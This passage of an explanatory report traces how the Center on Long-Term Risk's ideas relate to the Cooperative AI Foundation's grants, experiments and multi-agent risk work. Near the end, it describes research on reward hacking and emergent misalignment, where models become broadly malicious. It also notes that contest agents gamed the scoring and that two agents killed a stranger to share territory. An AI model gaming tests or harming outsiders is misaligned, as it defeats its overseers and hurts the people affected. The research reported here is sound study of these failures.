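This line of work is the best evidence that CLR's ideas reached the field that CAIF supports. CLR's archived page *Priority areas* lists the 2021 paper as CLR research under Caspar Oesterheld's name alone, although Vincent Conitzer was its co-author. The version of the paper on CLR's website lists both as affiliated with FOCAL, Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon. Oesterheld had earlier developed part of the idea at CLR, which may explain the difference.

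Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, links all three organisations. According to CAIF's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg had been a summer fellow at CLR and a visiting scholar at FOCAL before giving a CAIF seminar on 26 March 2026, the first in a series about the work of CAIF's fellows. CLR held a workshop on safe Pareto improvements that February and published DiGiovanni's agenda in April, with thanks to Sauerberg and Oesterheld for their input. Sauerberg mentored one of CLR's fellows that summer.

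In their November 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld extended the method to players who can pay each other or sell an outsider a bet on the result. They proved that with such bets, a safe Pareto improvement exists in almost any game where the players' interests are not strictly opposed.

CAIF gave the idea a platform, but CLR and FOCAL did most of the thinking. Few people worked on it. CLR's *Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program*, the announcement of a course held in August 2026, estimated that the whole area had about two and a half full-time posts.

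### Whether anyone can know that the work helps

Clifton raised a more basic objection in January 2025. After six years working on s-risks, Clifton had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether work against them reduces or increases total suffering. Philosophers call this cluelessness. It is a stronger claim than that the benefits are small or uncertain, because it leaves no reason to expect any benefit.

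The accept-or-demand game gives a small example of the difficulty. In the middle row of the table, making a clash less damaging hurts both sides, even though it sounds like an obvious improvement. A real conflict between AI systems would have many more such effects, and nobody could work them out in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk had anticipated this problem. In its 2021 review, it admitted that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not robust enough to act on yet.

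The rest of CLR's conceptual research team, including DiGiovanni, came to a view similar to Clifton's, but the other staff and the board did not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that long-term effects are hard to predict and that the low probability of s-risks makes it harder to find actions that reliably help. They remained convinced that CLR should continue and promised to consider the objection when they reviewed its strategy, but they did not explain how anyone could tell that the work does more good than harm.

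CLR's conceptual research now concentrates on getting AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). DiGiovanni, who leads that work, calls these improvements unusually robust because they need not raise either side's demands, which could cause more conflict, or lower them, which could leave that side open to exploitation. The work could still do harm in other ways, and DiGiovanni warns that attempts to get AI companies to protect the option of using safe Pareto improvements could have large unintended effects.

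The objection could apply to CAIF as well. Clifton thought it plausible that people are clueless about efforts to improve total welfare in general, and a grant that makes AI systems more cooperative will have distant effects that nobody can foresee. But CAIF focuses mainly on the next 10 to 20 years, and some of the benefits it hopes for, such as agreements that would otherwise have failed, should be visible within that time. Its case also does not depend on preventing one unlikely catastrophe. Someone who values those benefits for their own sake therefore has a reason to support CAIF that CLR cannot offer for its work on s-risks, although anyone who insists on counting every effect into the far future has the same problem with both. Clifton joined CAIF's board five months after announcing the change of mind.

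## What the experiments and grants show

In 2021, CLR researchers and Allan Dafoe, CAIF's first chair and lead author on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, worked on a problem that both organisations care about: two AI systems may each want a fair deal but disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) built small games to study this disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Three of the six authors, including Jesse Clifton, worked at CLR. Julian Stastny did part of the research as an intern there, and CLR supported Johannes Treutlein's work.

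### Fair agents that cannot agree

In the simplest game, two players want to go to a concert together. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second picks Bach | Second picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other, so neither is tempted to cheat. But impartial people could disagree about where the players should go. Bach gives the larger total (5 against 4), while Stravinsky is better for whoever does worse (2 against 1). Tossing a coin gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed. If one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to help the worse-off player, both agents may get nothing.

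A second game is played on a grid where two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, while a "Disagreement coin" is for one player alone. Sharing every Cooperation coin gives the largest total but favours one player. A more equal arrangement lets the other player occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

For comparison, Stastny and colleagues used two games with one obvious way to cooperate. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player is tempted to betray the other, though both are better off if neither does. The other was a game in which players gain 1 for picking up any coin but lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour, so they should each take only coins of their own colour.

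The agents learned in one of two ways. With LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), an agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what its opponent learns next. The other method is a form of tit-for-tat. The developer picks a standard of fairness, and the agent learns one strategy that serves this standard and another that punishes its partner. It switches to the second when its partner seems to be cheating.

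The experiments mainly compared agents that had trained together with agents from separate training runs that first met in the test. In the two comparison games, strangers usually cooperated. In the concert and two-coin games, strangers with the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and strangers with different standards did much worse.

The next table gives the scores of tit-for-tat agents from separate runs in the two-coin game. A score of 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

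| | Second agent maximises the total | Second agent also values equality | Second agent accepts either standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent also values equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent accepts either standard | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Clashing standards did severe harm in one arrangement (a score of 0.12) and almost none in the other (0.92), probably because only one player can gain from a more equal split. If that player values equality, it takes some Disagreement coins, and a partner that cares only about the total mistakes this for cheating and retaliates. If the players swap standards, the partner would allow the other player to take those coins, but that player never tries to. The average score across both arrangements is 0.52, so reporting only the 0.12 would exaggerate the problem.

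The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts more than one standard. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the behaviour fits another standard on its list. If so, it keeps picking a standard from the list at random until the two agents' standards match. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the worst pairing, making the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91.

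But stubborn partners can exploit flexible agents. In the concert game, a flexible first player that meets a partner set on Stravinsky gets 2 when it could have had 4. Each owner therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents get nothing. This resembles the problem in the accept-or-demand game, except that both sides can now sincerely claim to be fair.

A better algorithm cannot remove this trade-off entirely. An agreement is stable if neither agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. If the first agent uses its strategy from a stable agreement on Bach and the second uses its strategy from a stable agreement on Stravinsky, the first can average at most 2 per round. If it got more, the first agent in the Stravinsky agreement could also gain by switching to that strategy, so the agreement would not be stable. By the same reasoning, the second can average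 at most 1. Agents that do better than this with unfamiliar agents must have given up some protection against exploitation.

These were small games between two players who knew each other's payoffs exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of standards by hand. They also discarded some runs of the concert game in which an agent trained to maximise the total payoff had learned the equal outcome instead. The experiments show how much damage clashing standards can do, but they don't measure how often real developers would choose standards that clash.

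### Language models among strangers

Later experiments put language models in similar situations. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues trained two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This was an easier problem than the concert game because both drivers wanted the ambulance to get through. A brief message could have settled which way to turn, but two negotiators may each still prefer their own idea of fairness after a long talk.

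CAIF and Google DeepMind sponsored a 2024 contest that came closer to real bargaining. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike or negotiate an alliance between villages through written conversation with unfamiliar partners. On a scale from the worst possible result (0) to the best (1), the average score was 0.426. Agents did 10 to 20 percentage points worse when a task called for persuasion, negotiation or following conventions.

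The best agents also differed most clearly from the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent, in their skill at persuasion. This is awkward for a funder that wants differential progress, because persuasion is as useful for manipulating people as for making peace.

The scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers acknowledged that it sometimes failed to produce relevant text. Better models should agree more easily when their goals align. Hammond and colleagues expect this too, but they warn that greater capability could worsen conflict between agents with different goals. Neither study gave language models rival standards of fairness, so neither tests directly whether the 2021 result holds for them.

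### What CAIF has paid for

By July 2025, CAIF had published details of 17 grants, worth roughly $3.7 million in total, and had made four more that it had not yet described. CAIF says one of its first grants, of £166,370, helped to start the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) at Oxford. The grant paid for the lab's first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The lab studies agents that take account of how other agents learn and sometimes try to influence that learning. Its head, Jakob Foerster, had led the development of LOLA, one of the methods used in the 2021 experiments.

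CAIF also gave $134,175 for a 2023 contest that drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. The contest used Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn from rewards in a shared environment. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which Clifton and CAIF's research director, Lewis Hammond, co-wrote, describes the contest's measures and results.

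Each team trained agents for four worlds. In one, players had to divide their time between cleaning up for everyone and collecting rewards for themselves. The organisers then tested the agents alongside unfamiliar agents in 51 new scenarios. The team's agents were in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. A team's score was the average reward of its own agents. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best existing method.

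The winning team wrote separate fixed rules for each world, including a way to tell its own agents from strangers. Such a distinction could lead to strangers being harmed. In a video of one scenario, two submitted agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. Teams with high scores often left strangers badly off. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation was not needed, and that some lower-scoring agents were better cooperators.

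The contest was meant to promote differential progress, but it rewarded agents for helping their own group in ways that harmed others. Trivedi and colleagues admitted that they had not foreseen how entrants would use hand-written rules to exploit the scoring, and suggested also measuring how the strangers fare. The episode shows that cooperation is hard to measure, even in a simulation where the organisers can see every reward.

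Later grants moved towards language models, norms and coercion:

| Project | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, deception and moral reasoning in language models | University of Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 |
| How norms emerge among self-interested agents | University of Washington | $293,574 |
| Learning a new partner's norms quickly | New York University | $150,974 |
| Measuring AI systems' ability to coerce | Uppsala University | 639,830 kronor (about $65,000) |
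| Risks to peace from interacting AI agents | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor (about $40,000) |

The project on norms includes GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. Hammond and colleagues noted that even the most advanced of the 15 models in an early study kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. The Uppsala project studies how commitments can serve both helpful and harmful ends, a concern CLR shares.

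CLR's priorities account for a small part of this portfolio. The two Swedish projects and CAIF's grant to CLR for work on spite and similar goals total about $200,000, roughly 5% of the published total. CAIF gave another $500,000 to FOCAL, the Carnegie Mellon lab that CLR helped bring about. But it gave the same amount to a Stanford project on how people judge whether someone has helped or hindered another, and $233,264 to a Harvard project on combining a group's preferences. None of the 17 descriptions mentions s-risks.

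CLR's own fund makes very different grants. Its *CLR Fund* page lists 46 up to March 2026, many of them scholarships or a few months' pay for someone who might go on to work on s-risks. Topics include safe Pareto improvements, the suffering of wild animals and the moral psychology of digital minds. In explaining a 2021 grant, the fund's managers called "Cooperative AI" one of CLR's priority areas, so CLR saw the new field as part of its own programme even though CAIF's was broader.

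### A researcher both charities funded

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has received money from both organisations. CLR's fund paid the university $251,060 in October 2021 for two years of work on empirical game-theoretic analysis. Researchers using this method simulate many combinations of strategies to estimate the payoffs, then analyse the resulting game. Wellman was to extend the method and apply it to AI agents that bargain.

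The fund's managers hoped the project would draw attention to bargaining within multi-agent reinforcement learning and give other researchers tools. They disagreed about how valuable this line of research was, but decided it was "a bet worth taking". In 2024, CAIF began funding Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty with $347,424 for a related project to measure how cooperative AI agents are. The new measures are meant to capture both how much an agent cares about others' welfare and how skilfully it promotes that welfare.

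CLR's grant came first and may have helped Wellman develop ideas that later appealed to CAIF. But Wellman was already a senior professor with ties to two organisations concerned with AI risk, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute. CAIF could easily have found Wellman without CLR's help.

Grant lists are generally limited as evidence of influence. They show who paid whom, how much and for what, which is enough to establish that the two charities' interests overlap. They seldom show who suggested an applicant, which proposals a funder turned down, or whether the work would have gone ahead anyway. They also miss influence that involves no money. For example, CAIF's list doesn't show that its first chair and CLR's researchers had studied bargaining together.

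### Where conflict fits among multi-agent risks

The report that contains the driving experiment is CAIF's most complete account of what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. Hammond led a group of 44 authors. Clifton was one of six organisers, and Wellman and Caspar Oesterheld were among the major contributors. At least seven of the authors, including Foerster and FOCAL's head, Vincent Conitzer, had received CAIF grants. According to the report, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

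Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to pursue it. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as when pricing programs work together to keep prices high.

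Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, when agents know things that others do not
- network effects, when a small change or error spreads through many connected agents
- selection pressures, when training or competition favours harmful traits
- destabilising dynamics, when agents that react to each other set off a runaway process such as a market crash
- commitment and trust, when agents cannot make believable promises or can make believable threats
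- emergent agency, when a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has
- multi-agent security, when groups of agents create new openings for attack

CLR's concerns appear in several places. The discussion of conflict covers coercion and extortion, and cites Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on safe Pareto improvements as one way to make agents less prone to fight. In the discussion of selection pressures, the authors share CLR's suspicion that competitive training could produce spiteful agents. The discussion of commitment warns of threats and of rival commitments that nobody can take back. One example is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

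The authors called Clifton's research agenda for CLR highly relevant to their work, which is stronger evidence of intellectual influence than any of the grants. But conflict is only one of the three failures in the report, which gives collusion equal standing and has no main category about suffering.

### CAIF turns to crowds of agents, CLR to character

In June 2026, CAIF opened a fund worth up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the British agency ARIA and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. That is nearly three times the value of the 17 published grants. Projects last one or two years, and smaller ones can receive up to $300,000. CAIF lists four priorities: realistic test environments; the science of agent networks; systems for identity, reputation and commitment; and ways to monitor and control large groups of agents. The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn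 2026.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* page lists three papers that inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and CAIF (the report on multi-agent risks). Clifton's agenda is listed further down as one of 13 earlier works on which the three papers build. CLR's ideas are part of the fund's background, but larger institutions now help set its direction. Schmidt Sciences runs the call. In 2023 and 2024, CAIF relied almost entirely on Macroscopic Ventures (formerly CERR, then Polaris Ventures) for funding.

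CLR has moved much of its experimental work from groups of agents to the character of a single model. One reason is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more generally. CLR researchers contributed to the original paper on this effect and to another in which models developed it after training on examples of "reward hacking", or gaming a test instead of doing the task. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes malicious personas as an alignment failure that is especially worrying for s-risks.

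CLR also led work on a possible remedy called inoculation prompting. When training a model on flawed examples, trainers add an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait. The model tends to associate the trait with the instruction and shows less of it once the instruction is removed. Anthropic found that the technique could prevent the wider misalignment that reward hacking causes. In 2026 CLR published one paper on a confounding factor in such results and another on an improved method. It then decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

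Safe Pareto improvements remain the other half of CLR's programme, and the two halves have begun to use similar methods. In 2026, CLR tested whether language models would make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements, and it is building a benchmark of how well models reason about them. According to CLR, six of its eight summer fellows in 2026 chose to work on personas and one chose safe Pareto improvements.

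CAIF's report excludes risks that a single AI system could pose in much the same way, so most research on personas falls outside its scope. Spite is an exception, because competition with other agents may produce it. CAIF and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, have funded CLR's research on whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in other settings. CLR had not published the results as of its 2025 review.
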